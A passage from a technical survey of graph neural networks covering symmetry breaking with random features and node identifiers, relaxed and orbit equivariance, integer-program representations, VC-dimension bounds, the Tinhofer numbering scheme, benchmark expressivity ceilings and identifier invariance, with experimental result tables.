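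Training can still fail, even with random features, if the answer in the training data is always $\{1,3\}$. The draw above gives that answer, but the draw 0.6, 0.9, 0.2, 0.4 is just as likely, and equivariance then forces the network to select $\{2,4\}$, which is wrong at every node. A network that always selects an opposite pair has an average squared error of 2, while one that outputs $1/2$ everywhere has an error of 1, so training again favours the average. The loss has to be lowest for both solutions. One such loss is the number of edges whose two ends receive the same output.

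### Relaxed equivariance

The physicist Pierre Curie wrote in 1894 that the symmetries of causes reappear in their effects. Kaba and Ravanbakhsh (2023), in *Symmetry Breaking and Equivariant Neural Networks*, apply this principle to equivariant functions, whose outputs keep every symmetry of their inputs, and propose a weaker requirement. A function $f$ satisfies relaxed equivariance if, for every input and every renumbering $P$, the input has an automorphism with matrix $S$ such that

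$$f(PAP^\top,PX)=P\,S\,f(A,X).$$

Ordinary equivariance requires this equation to hold with $S$ equal to the identity.

Suppose $f$ returns $(1,0,1,0)$ for the 4-cycle. Rotating the numbering by one node leaves the adjacency matrix unchanged, so $f$ returns $(1,0,1,0)$ again. Ordinary equivariance would require $(0,1,0,1)$, but relaxed equivariance allows $(1,0,1,0)$ because $S$ can be the rotation in the opposite direction. The 24 numberings of a 4-cycle produce three different adjacency matrices, and $f$ may mark either pair of opposite nodes for each, which allows $2^3=8$ different functions. It may not mark an opposite pair for one matrix and an adjacent pair for another. If a graph's only symmetry is the identity, the relaxed and ordinary requirements are the same.

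Xie and Smidt (2024), in *Equivariant Symmetry Breaking Sets*, describe the same freedom using sets. An equivariant function can return the set of both solutions, and any rule that picks one of them satisfies relaxed equivariance. Relaxed equivariance requires consistency between numberings, so a function that always returned an adjacent pair would also satisfy it.

Kaba and Ravanbakhsh see a practical problem with adding random values. Suppose a continuous network's output can change by at most $k$ times the change in its input. Rotating the output $(1,0,1,0)$ by one node changes it by a distance of 2, so the same rotation must change the list of random values by at least $2/k$, which is 0.2 for $k=10$. The random values therefore can't be very small, and larger ones may reduce accuracy on new data. They instead derive linear layers with relaxed equivariance, but they report no experiments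 and warn that finding suitable weights could take a lot of computation when there are many symmetries.

### Drawing a numbering at random

Lawrence, Portilheiro and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Equivariant Networks with Probabilistic Symmetry Breaking*, characterise all equivariant distributions over answers. Applied to graphs, their theorem states that the distribution of an answer $Y$ for a graph $G$ is equivariant exactly when one can generate $Y$ as

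$$Y=f(G,\pi,\varepsilon),$$

where $\pi$ is a random numbering of the nodes, $\varepsilon$ is a random number between 0 and 1, and renumbering $G$ and $\pi$ together renumbers the output of $f$.

A canonical numbering gives each graph a standard adjacency matrix, and $\pi$ is drawn uniformly from the numberings that produce this matrix. There is one such numbering for each automorphism of the graph. A 4-cycle has 8 such numberings out of 24 possible ones, and the path of five nodes has 2 out of 120. The Frucht graph has 1 out of 479,001,600, so drawing its numbering takes no randomness. Lawrence and colleagues prove that no other equivariant way of drawing a numbering uses less randomness.

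The number $\varepsilon$ can determine choices unrelated to symmetry. For example, a path of four nodes has three non-adjacent pairs, $\{1,3\}$, $\{2,4\}$ and $\{1,4\}$. Reversing the path exchanges the first two, so they must have equal probability, but $\{1,4\}$ may have any probability. The value of $\varepsilon$ can determine whether $f$ returns $\{1,4\}$.

Canonical numberings are hard to compute, so the practical method, SymPE, uses an approximation:

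1. A small network computes one number for each node.
2. A sorting procedure puts the nodes in order of these numbers and breaks ties.
3. The node in position $j$ receives the $j$-th row of a learned table as an extra feature.
4. The main equivariant network processes the graph with these features.

On the path of five nodes, the first step can separate the three colour classes. If the second step breaks the two remaining ties independently at random, there are four possible numberings instead of the ideal two. On the 4-cycle, all 24 numberings remain possible. The method still works, because the theorem also holds for any equivariant random input that almost surely leaves no symmetry. Independent normally distributed values at the nodes meet this condition, so plain random features are enough in theory. Lawrence and colleagues expect learning to be easier with less randomness.

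In their first experiment, a model compresses a random graph into one vector per node and then predicts each edge from the distance between its two nodes' vectors. An equivariant network predicts the same neighbours for interchangeable nodes, which occur in at least 44% of the graphs.

| Extra input | Cross-entropy | Wrongly predicted edges |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0 | 3.9% |
| Random features | 10.1 | 2.3% |
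| Uniformly random numbering | 5.7 | 1.3% |
| Laplacian eigenvectors | 5.6 | 0.98% |
| SymPE | 3.7 | 0.77% |

This task avoids the problem of arbitrary training answers. Interchangeable nodes must get different vectors, but the edges to predict are the same however the method breaks the ties. The last three rows differ from plain random features, which supports the view that the form of the randomness matters in training.

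The second experiment generates small molecules with DiGress, a diffusion model that learns to reverse random changes to a graph. After these changes, atoms that differed in the original molecule can become interchangeable. SymPE lowered the negative log-likelihood, which measures how poorly the model fits the data, from 129.7 to 30.3, while random features lowered it to 126.5. Adding the encoding to single atoms gave 128.8, so nearly all of the gain came from adding it to pairs of atoms. The share of chemically valid molecules rose from 95.4% to 96.1%, which is within the variation between runs of DiGress.

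Breaking ties alone is unlikely to explain such a large gain in likelihood. If the tie-breaks are independent of the original molecule, the best prediction made separately for each pair of atoms is still an average, as on the 4-cycle. The encoding may also help the network distinguish atoms that were never interchangeable.

The third experiment closely resembles the 4-cycle task. An Ising model is a grid of magnetic spins that point up or down, with an energy that depends on how neighbouring spins interact. If the energy is lower when neighbours point in opposite directions, the lowest-energy pattern is a checkerboard, and flipping every spin gives another. The network received the interaction strengths and was trained directly on the energy, so both checkerboards scored equally well. An equivariant convolutional network without symmetry breaking predicted neither checkerboards nor stripes.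 SymPE reached a lower average energy than every method Lawrence and colleagues compared it with on test problems rotated by 90 degrees, but one of those methods did slightly better on unrotated problems.

### Orbit-equivariant networks

Chemists sometimes replace atoms in a drug molecule to change its properties. Fluroxene has three interchangeable fluorine atoms, and replacing one with chlorine and another with bromine makes the molecule dissolve more easily in fats. It does not matter which fluorine atom gets which replacement, but an equivariant network must give all three the same output.

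In *Orbit-Equivariant Graph Neural Networks* (2024), Morris, Cuenca Grau and Horrocks require only that renumbering the graph leaves the multiset of outputs in each orbit unchanged. The outputs for the three fluorine atoms must always be one fluorine, one chlorine and one bromine, in any arrangement.

Orbit-equivariance is weaker than relaxed equivariance. On the 4-cycle, $(1,0,1,0)$ and $(1,1,0,0)$ contain the same multiset of outputs, so an orbit-equivariant function may assign 1 to opposite nodes under one numbering and to adjacent nodes under another. The two requirements do not differ for the three fluorine atoms, because every rearrangement of them is an automorphism.

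Matthew Morris and colleagues propose two designs. Both run an ordinary message-passing network and then use colour refinement to sort the nodes into colour classes. Orbit-Indiv numbers the nodes within each class and passes each node's vector and number to a small neural network. Orbit-Transform predicts a default output for each class and up to $m-1$ exceptions, which it assigns to nodes by their storage order. Both designs are orbit-equivariant on graphs whose colour classes match their orbits.

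Neither design passes messages after distinguishing the nodes, so neither can coordinate the nodes' answers. On a 4-cycle, Orbit-Indiv can learn to select the nodes numbered 1 and 2, but a random numbering puts those two nodes opposite each other with probability only $1/3$.

The first dataset contains 961 drug molecules. The task is to replace at most one atom so that the molecule becomes as poorly soluble in fats as possible. In the other two datasets, the network must find the largest orbits of a molecule and distribute labels within them. In the two-label version, one node of each largest orbit gets label 2 and the rest get label 1. In the six-label version, the labels 2 to 6 go to one node each. All other nodes get label 0. The table gives the percentage of test graphs with every output correct, ignoring how outputs are arranged within each orbit.

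| Network | Drug molecules | Two labels | Six labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph convolutional network | 52.4 | 0 | 0 |
| With identifiers | 66.1 | 20.0 | 66.8 |
| With random features | 63.6 | 0.0 | 44.9 |
| Orbit-Indiv | 69.9 | 51.9 | 83.4 |
| Orbit-Transform | 57.1 | 47.9 | 10.6 |

The two zeros in the first row follow from equivariance. Random features also scored zero on two labels. Giving label 2 to the node with the largest random value in each largest orbit would solve the task, so this zero was a failure of training.

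The results on drug molecules are weaker evidence about symmetry. Only 156 of the 961 molecules require different outputs for interchangeable atoms, so an equivariant function could solve the other 84%. The plain network solved only 52.4%, and even Orbit-Indiv stayed below 84%. Some of the improvement may therefore come from effects of the extra input other than separating interchangeable atoms.

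For the label datasets, Matthew Morris and colleagues sort the outputs and the correct labels within each orbit before comparing them, so the loss doesn't depend on which node in the orbit gets which label. This solves the training problem for fluorine atoms, but on the 4-cycle it would wrongly count an adjacent pair as correct.

### Integer programs

An integer linear program asks for whole numbers that minimise a weighted sum and satisfy a list of linear constraints. Companies use such programs to plan transport and work schedules. The 4-cycle task becomes one if each variable may be 0 or 1 and the constraints are

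$$x_1+x_2=1,\quad x_2+x_3=1,\quad x_3+x_4=1,\quad x_4+x_1=1.$$

Researchers represent an optimization program for a message-passing network as a graph with one node for each variable and one for each constraint. An edge connects each variable to every constraint it appears in, and node and edge features record the numbers in the program. In this example, the graph is an 8-cycle in which variables and constraints alternate.

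Chen, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *On Representing Mixed-Integer Linear Programs by Graph Neural Networks*, call a program foldable if colour refinement leaves two of its variables or two of its constraints with the same colour. The 4-cycle program is foldable because all its variables share a colour. A message-passing network can also be unable to determine whether a foldable program has a solution. If six binary variables are arranged in a 6-cycle and neighbours must take different values, alternating zeros and ones is a solution. If the six variables are arranged in two triangles instead, there is no solution, because two values cannot alternate around a cycle of odd length. The network gives the same output for both programs.

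Ziang Chen and colleagues prove that for every finite collection of non-foldable programs, some message-passing network can predict whether a solution exists, the best value and an optimal solution, to any desired precision. Adding random features extends these results to foldable programs. The proof for predicting solutions assumes that every variable has finite upper and lower limits. The theorem does not bound the size of the network, so it does not imply that hard programs are easy to solve.

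The ties arise because the variables must be whole numbers. If the variables in the 4-cycle program can take any value between 0 and 1, the solutions are $(t,1-t,t,1-t)$ for every $t$ in that range. The one with the smallest sum of squares is $(1/2,1/2,1/2,1/2)$, which an equivariant network can return. If a linear program has a finite optimal value, exactly one of its optimal solutions has the smallest sum of squares, so finding that solution never requires a choice between interchangeable variables.

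Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When GNNs meet symmetry in ILPs*, report that about 32% of the programs in MIPLIB, a standard collection of real problems, have symmetry. Their method finds the orbits of the variables and assigns random numbers only within orbits that contain at least two variables. If ten variables form five interchangeable pairs, there are $2^5=32$ ways to number the pairs, compared with 3,628,800 ways to number all ten variables. The saving depends on the orbits being small. All four variables of the 4-cycle program lie in one orbit, so they still have 24 numberings. Unlike Orbit-Indiv, this method adds the numbers before message passing, so the network can use them to coordinate the variables.

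Qian Chen and colleagues also require that if a renumbering turns one program and its added features into another program and its features, it must also turn the first program's training solution into the second's. The two draws for the 4-cycle with the fixed answer $\{1,3\}$ violate this condition, so the training loss cannot reach zero. In their experiments on programs with many symmetries, numbering within orbits sped up training and improved predictions compared with earlier kinds of added features.

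### When interchangeable nodes share the answer

The six carbon atoms in a benzene ring are interchangeable, and whether a network should give them different outputs depends on the task. To turn benzene into dichlorobenzene, the network must choose two of the six positions for chlorine atoms, so it has to break the tie among them. But if the task is to predict the electric charge on each carbon atom, it should return six equal values.

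Averaging the outputs within each orbit removes such differences. When the correct value is the same throughout an orbit, averaging never increases the squared error. For example, if the charge prediction is 0.1 too high at three atoms and 0.1 too low at the other three, the average is correct. In the 4-cycle task, averaging would turn a correct selection back into $1/2$ at every node.

The right approach therefore depends on what the automorphisms do to a correct answer. If they all leave it unchanged, ordinary equivariance is the right requirement. If they turn it into other equally good answers, the network should pick one of these at random. If they turn it into a wrong answer, the graph is missing relevant information. For example, two hydrogen atoms can be interchangeable in a molecule's graph but have different surroundings in three-dimensional space. If their measured properties differ,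 a random tie-break assigns the two values correctly only half the time, so the network needs the atoms' spatial arrangement as input.

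## Training data and benchmark accuracy with identifiers, 2022 to 2025

Identifiers help only if a network can learn to use them from a limited number of examples. A graph of seven nodes can be numbered in up to 5,040 distinct ways, and a training set contains few of them. Learning theory gives estimates of how much extra data a network needs to learn to use identifiers. Counts on standard datasets show how often a task needs more distinguishing power than colour refinement provides.

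### VC dimension

The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension measures how many examples a class of functions can memorise. Networks that answer yes or no about a graph shatter a set of $m$ graphs if, for each of the $2^m$ ways to assign yes or no to these graphs, some choice of weights gives those answers. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set they shatter. If it is high, a network may fit its training data by memorising it, and it needs more training examples before its training accuracy is good evidence of accuracy on new graphs.

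Message-passing networks with constant features cannot shatter a set that contains both a pair of triangles and a 6-cycle, because they give both graphs the same answer. *WL meet VC* (Morris, Geerts and colleagues, 2023) proves that, for graphs with at most $n$ nodes and features made of a fixed number of zeros and ones, the VC dimension of networks with $L$ layers equals the largest number of graphs that $L$ rounds of colour refinement can tell apart. The VC dimension cannot be higher, because graphs with the same colours get the same answer. It reaches this value because a wide enough network can compute the colours and then use its readout to give each graph any desired answer.

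If graphs can have any size, this number is infinite, and so is the VC dimension. *A note on the VC dimension of 1-dimensional GNNs* (2024) proves that the VC dimension is infinite even for networks with one layer and a single parameter.

Morris and colleagues also trained networks of different depths on standard datasets. The table shows results for two of these datasets, Mutagenicity (4,337 molecules) and Enzymes (600 proteins). "Distinct graphs" is the number of graphs that colour refinement tells apart after as many rounds as the network has layers. The gap is training accuracy minus test accuracy, in percentage points.

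| Layers | Mutagenicity: distinct graphs | Gap | Test accuracy | Enzymes: distinct graphs | Gap | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,819 | 1.5 | 75.7% | 385 | 7.0 | 33.7% |
| 1 | 3,624 | 8.9 | 82.0% | 595 | 14.4 | 52.3% |
| 2 | 4,239 | 14.4 | 82.5% | 595 | 39.9 | 62.7% |
| 3 | 4,317 | 16.6 | 82.8% | 595 | 39.4 | 58.7% |
| 4 | 4,317 | 16.4 | 82.7% | 595 | 37.1 | 62.7% |

On Mutagenicity, the gap and the number of distinct graphs level off together, which is consistent with the theory. On Enzymes, the gap almost triples between one and two layers although the number of distinct graphs stays the same. Extra layers also add weights, which may explain part of the increase. Test accuracy mostly rose as the gap widened. Morris and colleagues note that VC bounds do not explain how networks with far more weights than training examples generalise.

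### Counting numbered graphs

*On the Expressivity and Sample Complexity of Node-Individualized Graph Neural Networks* (Pellizzoni, Schulz and colleagues, 2024) extends this result to networks with added node features. The VC dimension is then the number of graphs that colour refinement can tell apart after the features are added. If two draws of identifiers turn one graph into two different numbered graphs, both count towards this number.

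Seven nodes form 21 pairs, and each pair may or may not have an edge, so there are $2^{21}=2{,}097{,}152$ graphs with seven numbered nodes. Up to isomorphism there are only 1,044.

| Features | VC dimension on seven-node graphs |
|---|---|
| Constant | below 1,044 |
| Equivariant encoding that separates all graphs | 1,044 |
| Arbitrary numbers from 1 to 7 | 2,097,152 |
| Random features with 1,000 possible values | about $4\times10^{23}$ |

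With constant features, the VC dimension stays below 1,044 because colour refinement cannot distinguish some graphs, such as the 7-cycle and the triangle with a separate 4-cycle. Separating every graph therefore adds little to the VC dimension by itself. Nearly all of the increase comes from arbitrary numbering, which gives the network many versions of the same graph. A graph with $a$ automorphisms has $n!/a$ numbered versions. The triangle and 4-cycle together have 48 automorphisms, so they have $5040/48=105$ versions. Most large graphs have no symmetry, so arbitrary numbering multiplies the VC dimension by roughly $n!$.

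In theory, equivariant encodings such as return probabilities and pattern counts need fewer samples because they give each graph only one version, whatever order its nodes are stored in. Laplacian eigenvectors can give a graph several versions because their signs and bases are arbitrary.

With $m$ training graphs and VC dimension $d$, the gap between training and test error is at most about $\sqrt{2d/m}$, ignoring logarithmic factors and a term for the chance of an unlucky sample. Reducing this bound to 0.1 requires $m=200d$ examples, which is about 209,000 for $d=1{,}044$ and 419 million for arbitrary numbering. Both figures far exceed the number of different inputs, so the bound is very pessimistic. It is more useful for comparing kinds of features than for choosing the size of a training set.

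The counts also assume networks large enough to memorise every distinguishable graph. For networks with $P$ weights, $L$ simple layers and the ReLU function, Morris, Geerts and colleagues prove a bound of order $LP\log(uP)$, where $u$ is the largest number of colours in any one graph. Identifiers raise $u$ to at most $n$. If each identifier is a single number, $P$ hardly changes, so the bound grows logarithmically with $n$. A network of ordinary size may therefore need much less extra data than the table suggests.

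Most methods also draw new identifiers at every pass through the training data. If training covered every numbering of every graph, the VC dimension would fall to that of an invariant network, but there are usually far too many numberings to cover. Pellizzoni and colleagues leave the effect of redrawing identifiers as an open problem. *Using Random Noise Equivariantly to Boost Graph Neural Networks Universally* (2025) proposes layers that are equivariant to certain rearrangements of random features, so that the network does not have to learn each arrangement separately.

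### The Tinhofer scheme

One can also keep the identifiers but make fewer arbitrary choices. Pellizzoni and colleagues use an algorithm by Tinhofer that numbers the nodes as follows:

1. Run colour refinement until the colours stop splitting.
2. If every node has its own colour, number the nodes in the order of their colours and stop.
3. Otherwise, take the first colour that several nodes share, pick one of these nodes arbitrarily, and give it a new colour. Return to step 1.

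On the path of five nodes, colour refinement leaves the classes $\{1,5\}$, $\{2,4\}$ and $\{3\}$. If the algorithm picks node 1, its neighbour, node 2, then differs from node 4, so every node has its own colour after one more refinement. Picking node 5 instead gives the mirror image, which is the same numbered graph. The path therefore has one numbered version, compared with 60 under arbitrary numbering.

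The triangle with a separate 4-cycle is harder because all seven nodes start in one class. The algorithm may first pick a triangle node or a 4-cycle node. Each later choice is between nodes that are interchangeable given the earlier picks, so there are at most two versions instead of 105.

Tinhofer's algorithm always gives a single version of a graph if colour refinement distinguishes that graph from every non-isomorphic graph, which is true of almost all graphs, and it does so for some other graphs too. On graphs with a single version, the scheme adds nothing to the VC dimension beyond the number of non-isomorphic graphs. The algorithm takes time proportional to $(n+m)\log n$ for $n$ nodes and $m$ edges, so it is much faster than a canonical numbering that works for all graphs.

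In *Logical Expressiveness of Graph Neural Networks with Hierarchical Node Individualization*, Soeteman and ten Cate (2025) build the same idea into the network itself, which alternates between singling out nodes and refining their colours. Their networks form a hierarchy of increasing power that in the limit distinguishes all non-isomorphic graphs.

### Keeping similar graphs similar

VC dimension treats two graphs as either the same or different, but a network trained on one molecule should also do well on a molecule that differs in one atom. Covering numbers account for this similarity. The covering number of a dataset at radius $\varepsilon$ is the smallest number of reference graphs needed for the average distance from a graph in the dataset to its nearest reference graph to be at most $\varepsilon$.

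Pellizzoni and colleagues assume that a network's outputs for two inputs differ by at most $C$ times the distance between those inputs. They bound the generalization gap using the covering number divided by the number of training graphs. The bound is small if many training graphs lie close together and $C$ is small. For very large $C$, it leads to the same conclusion as the VC bound.

The Tinhofer scheme can make the node features of two similar graphs differ more than their labels do. Suppose a graph has two nodes labelled A and one each labelled B, C and D. The scheme might number them A0, A1, B2, C3, D4. Replacing B with E changes the order to A0, A1, C2, D3, E4, so three nodes have different features although only one label changed.

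The weak Tinhofer scheme avoids this by numbering nodes only within their colour class. The two graphs become A0, A1, B0, C0, D0 and A0, A1, C0, D0, E0, which still differ at only one node. Nodes with a unique colour need no number. The network can make the remaining distinctions by message passing.

### Experiments with the Tinhofer scheme

Pellizzoni and colleagues first tested how well networks handle new numberings of graphs they have already seen. They divided 4 to 20 skip-link graphs, or 10 random graphs with three neighbours per node, into two classes. The training set contained 1 to 1,000 copies of each graph with its nodes in different orders, and the test set contained 1,000 new copies. Networks using random features or random numbering needed several training copies of each graph to generalise, and more for larger graphs. Networks using the Tinhofer scheme classified skip-link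 graphs perfectly after training on a single copy of each, because the scheme converts every copy of such a graph to the same version.

Another test required networks to detect a pattern in graphs they had not seen. Each dataset had 1,000 graphs of 30 nodes, with three neighbours per node, and half of the graphs contained the pattern. Besides ordinary networks, Pellizzoni and colleagues tested EGONN, which cuts out the part of the graph around each node that is just large enough to hold the pattern, numbers the nodes in each part, and runs a small network on it. EGONN classifies a graph as containing the pattern if the small network outputs yes for any part. The table shows test accuracy.

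| Network | Numbering | Triangle | 4-cycle | 5-cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | none | 49.0% | 45.0% | 49.0% |
| Ordinary | random | 59.8% | 60.6% | 50.4% |
| Ordinary | Tinhofer | 62.0% | 61.4% | 47.0% |
| EGONN | none | 100% | 73.6% | 89.4% |
| EGONN | random | 100% | 93.2% | 90.6% |
| EGONN | Tinhofer | 100% | 99.6% | 99.6% |

The ordinary networks with numbering memorised the training graphs, reaching 100% accuracy on them. A less arbitrary numbering hardly helped, because the training set had only 900 of the hundreds of billions of such graphs. EGONN has far fewer cases to learn. For triangles, each part consists of a node and its three neighbours, and there are only four possible arrangements of edges among those neighbours. Most of the gain came from looking at small parts, and the Tinhofer scheme removed most of the remaining errors.

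On real data, the covering number matched the gap well for molecules. The next table gives results for two-layer networks on NCI1 (4,110 molecules) and COLLAB (5,000 collaboration networks of researchers, without node features), with the covering number as a share of the dataset size.

| Added features | NCI1: covering number | Test accuracy | Gap | COLLAB: covering number | Test accuracy | Gap |
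|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.09 | 81.8% | 18.1 | 0.21 | 75.3% | 0.0 |
| Random numbering | 0.72 | 67.4% | 32.6 | 0.49 | 75.1% | 18.1 |
| Random features | 0.71 | 68.0% | 32.0 | 0.55 | 72.1% | 19.6 |
| Tinhofer | 0.68 | 72.9% | 26.9 | 0.47 | 75.2% | 19.5 |
| Weak Tinhofer | 0.20 | 81.8% | 18.1 | 0.31 | 80.8% | 12.2 |
| Laplacian eigenvectors | 0.59 | 76.4% | 23.5 | 0.41 | 75.8% | 19.9 |

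No scheme improved accuracy on NCI1, and all but the weak Tinhofer scheme lowered it. On COLLAB, the Tinhofer scheme raised test accuracy by 5.5 points even though the gap between training and test accuracy widened, because the plain network had not fitted its training data well. Colour refinement already separates all non-isomorphic graphs in COLLAB, so the improvement probably came from easier training.

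Numbering nodes can also reduce the number of layers a network needs. Pellizzoni and colleagues selected 14 graphs from one real dataset and 15 from another that colour refinement needs six rounds to separate. A plain six-layer network did not come close to fitting all of them within 1,000 passes, while a one-layer network with the Tinhofer scheme learned them faster and more reliably.

### How often benchmarks need more than colour refinement

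In *1-WL Expressiveness Is (Almost) All You Need*, Zopf (2022) checked 11 standard graph classification datasets. After three rounds, colour refinement distinguished every non-isomorphic graph in ten of them, and 96% in the eleventh, a set of 188 molecules called MUTAG. One round was enough for eight of the datasets.

Zopf also computed the highest accuracy that any message-passing network could reach, by grouping graphs with the same colours and predicting the most common class in each group. The table gives these maximum accuracies after three rounds.

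| Dataset | Graphs with no identical copy | Ceiling with node labels | Ceiling with constant features |
|---|---|---|---|
| NCI1 | 97% | 99.8% | 99.4% |
| PROTEINS | 94% | 99.7% | 97.5% |
| MUTAG | 87% | 100% | 96.8% |
| Reddit, two classes | 100% | no labels | 100% |
| COLLAB | 78% | no labels | 98.0% |
| IMDB, two classes | 42% | no labels | 88.6% |
| IMDB, three classes | 19% | no labels | 63.3% |

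The maximum possible accuracies on IMDB, a collection of networks of film actors, are low because many of its graphs are exact copies of one another with different class labels. No invariant function can classify them all correctly. This limit is unrelated to colour refinement, and identifiers cannot remove it.

Measured accuracy is well below most of these ceilings. In experiments by Errica and colleagues, GIN with constant features reached 87.0% on the two-class Reddit threads, where the ceiling is 100%. On NCI1, the plain network above fitted nearly all its training graphs but misclassified 18% of the test graphs. Being able to distinguish more graphs would not directly fix either problem.

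A high accuracy ceiling shows only that a network could memorise the dataset. The number of users alone gives a ceiling of 83.9% on the two-class Reddit threads, but Errica and colleagues' baseline, which could use only that number, scored 72.1% on new threads. Colours may distinguish two graphs without revealing what matters for the task, so an added feature such as a cycle count can help a network even if the feature separates no more graphs.

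### When extra power helps

Such a feature can help or hurt, depending on which graphs it makes more similar or more different. In *Weisfeiler-Leman at the margin*, Franks, Morris and colleagues (2024) prove that adding pattern counts to colour refinement never brings two graphs closer under a standard distance based on their colours. The added counts can push apart graphs of different classes, which makes classification easier, but they can also push apart graphs of the same class, which makes it harder.

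Martirosyan, Mehrab and colleagues (2025) find a similar trade-off using Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a set of functions can fit random labels on a given dataset. Their bound grows with the number of colour classes that colour refinement produces, so finer colourings give weaker guarantees.

In *Graph Representational Learning*, Maskey, Paolino and colleagues (2025) tested the trade-off on graphs whose labels depended on the number of cycles. They trained increasingly powerful networks. The moderately powerful ones, such as message-passing networks with cycle counts as extra features, had the lowest test error, while the most powerful ones overfitted. When the researchers replaced labels in three real datasets with random ones, a network could still fit the training data, but its test error rose sharply.

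Their theory measures the distance between graphs by comparing the computation trees of their nodes, after adding the features that the more powerful network can detect. If graphs that are close by this measure tend to share a label, the error bound depends on the network's capacity and on how far the test graphs are from the nearest training graphs. Extra power therefore helps if it captures the structure that determines the labels. This favours a well-chosen pattern count over arbitrary identifiers, which can distinguish everything but don't make any graphs more similar to each other.

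### Were the benchmarks well chosen?

Counts like Zopf's describe existing datasets, which may be poor examples of what graph networks are for. Bechler-Speicher, Finkelshtein and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that the field relies too heavily on small molecules represented as two-dimensional graphs, which omit the atoms' positions in space even though these matter for many chemical properties. Standard chemistry software easily solves the ZINC task, yet researchers still report small improvements on it.

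Another objection is that the edges in a benchmark may not help with the task. In a citation network, the text of a paper may predict its topic better than its citations do. Bechler-Speicher and colleagues recommend always testing a baseline that ignores the edges, as Errica and colleagues did, and also criticise small datasets and poorly tuned baselines. A test set of one tenth of MUTAG, for example, contains 19 graphs, so a single graph changes accuracy by about five percentage points.

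They propose more work on combinatorial optimisation, where researchers can generate as many examples as they need. As the 4-cycle task showed, such problems are much more likely than molecule classification to need identifiers or randomness. The critique shows that the benchmark findings about colour refinement may not carry over to these tasks, but it does not show that the findings are wrong.

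### Predictions about nodes and links

Zopf's results are about distinguishing whole graphs, so they do not show how many nodes colour refinement separates within a graph. Colour refinement distinguishes two graphs if they have different numbers of nodes of one colour, even if most nodes within each graph share colours. For example, it distinguishes all the Reddit threads, although a thread can still contain interchangeable users.

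*Bridging Theory and Practice in Link Representation with Graph Neural Networks* (2025) proposes a measure of how common it is for no automorphism to map one link to another even though automorphisms map their endpoints to each other. In a 6-cycle, for example, this is true of a link between adjacent nodes and a link between opposite nodes. A network that computes each node's vector separately should perform worst on datasets where such links are common.

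The data requirements also differ for node and link prediction. The bounds above assume that training graphs are independent samples, but nodes in one graph influence each other through its edges. *Understanding Generalization in Node and Link Prediction* (2025) therefore treats these tasks as a separate problem. In many such tasks, the training and test nodes belong to the same graph, so the numbering can stay fixed, and what a network memorises about individual numbers remains useful at test time.

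## Making the answer independent of the identifiers, 2025 to 2026

Redrawing random identifiers at every pass is meant to make the network's output the same for every assignment of distinct identifiers, a property called identifier invariance. Averaging the output over all numberings of the nodes would guarantee this, but it takes far too long, so in practice invariance depends on training.

Invariance to the identifiers is the right aim when the graph alone determines the answer, such as when finding the nodes that lie in a triangle. But invariance makes leader election on a ring impossible, because rotating the identifiers around the ring must also move the leader that an equivariant network chooses.

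### The invariance ratio

In *Towards Invariance to Node Identifiers in Graph Neural Networks*, Bechler-Speicher, Eliasof and colleagues (2025) measured how close trained networks come to invariance. Each node's identifier was a set of 64 random features, redrawn at every pass. To test a node, the researchers redrew its identifier 10,000 times and recorded the proportion of redraws in which the predicted class stayed the same. The invariance ratio is the average of this proportion over all tested nodes, and it equals 1 if no redraw changes any prediction.

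If the true share for a node is 0.95, the estimate from 10,000 redraws usually falls within 0.004 of it. Rare changes can still go unnoticed. If a prediction changes in one draw out of 100,000, then 10,000 redraws miss the change 90% of the time.

For networks with sum aggregation and ReLU layers, no algorithm can decide whether a network is invariant. This follows from an earlier theorem that no algorithm can decide whether such a network ever outputs yes. Given any network without identifiers, one can build a second that outputs yes exactly when the first does and the node's identifier is positive. The second network is invariant exactly when the first never outputs yes, so a test for invariance would also decide whether the first ever outputs yes.

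Redrawing the identifiers at every pass did not produce invariance on real datasets. Bechler-Speicher and colleagues found that the ratio started below 1 and gradually fell during training, and in most cases it did not increase. The networks were apparently learning to use the identifiers' values.

A high ratio does not prove success, because a network that ignores its identifiers is perfectly invariant. *On the Utilization of Unique Node Identifiers in Graph Neural Networks* (Bechler-Speicher, Eliasof and colleagues, 2024) describes such a case, in which a network had to find the nodes in triangles. Redrawing the network's random features almost never changed its answers, but its accuracy was 74.9%, compared with 75.4% for the same network with a constant input.

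### Accuracy lost to random features

On real data, adding random features can make predictions worse. Bechler-Speicher and colleagues tested GraphConv, the sum-based network of Morris, Ritzert and colleagues, on predicting which molecules inhibit HIV. The score is the probability, as a percentage, that the network ranks an active molecule above an inactive one. GraphConv scored 70.27 with the atoms' chemical features alone and 56.44 with 64 random features added, not far above the 50 expected from guessing.

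Reducing the number of random features to eight did not help, and the score was 55.87. With eight random features, the average score fell in all 30 combinations of five architectures and six datasets, by between 0.8 and 18.5 points. The nodes in these datasets already have informative features, so identifiers added little and gave the networks something irrelevant to fit. The size of the drops is consistent with the earlier finding that arbitrary numbering greatly increases the training data a network may need.

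### Which layers should be invariant

A network can be invariant on all its training graphs and still depend on the identifiers elsewhere. Bechler-Speicher and colleagues prove this with a network that uses the identifiers to reconstruct the graph and then checks it against a list of the training graphs. The network returns an answer independent of the identifiers if the graph is on the list, and a sum that depends on them if it is not. The invariance ratio on training graphs is therefore weak evidence by itself of invariance on new graphs.

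Making every layer invariant to the identifiers would remove all their benefit. In a network with sum aggregation, the first layer's output at a node depends on the node's own input and its neighbours' inputs. If changing the identifiers never affects this output, the output can reflect only the ordinary features of the node and its neighbours. Later layers receive nothing else, so the network can compute only what a network without identifiers can.

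It is enough for the last layer to be invariant. Bechler-Speicher and colleagues prove that a three-layer network can then find the nodes in triangles, which no message-passing network with constant features can do. Their network works as follows:

1. Fixed functions turn each node's identifier into a vector with at least as many coordinates as the graph has nodes.
2. In the first layer, each node adds up its neighbours' vectors.
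3. In the second layer, the network computes the inner product of the two sums at the ends of each edge. Each node adds up the results for its edges.
4. In the third layer, each node outputs 1 if its total exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the nodes' vectors are perpendicular to each other and have length 1. The inner product for an edge then counts the common neighbours of its two ends, and the total at a node is twice the number of triangles through it. In the graph made of a triangle and a separate 4-cycle, the total is 2 at every triangle node and 0 at every 4-cycle node. Changing the identifiers changes the sums in the first layer but not the final output.

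### The ICON loss

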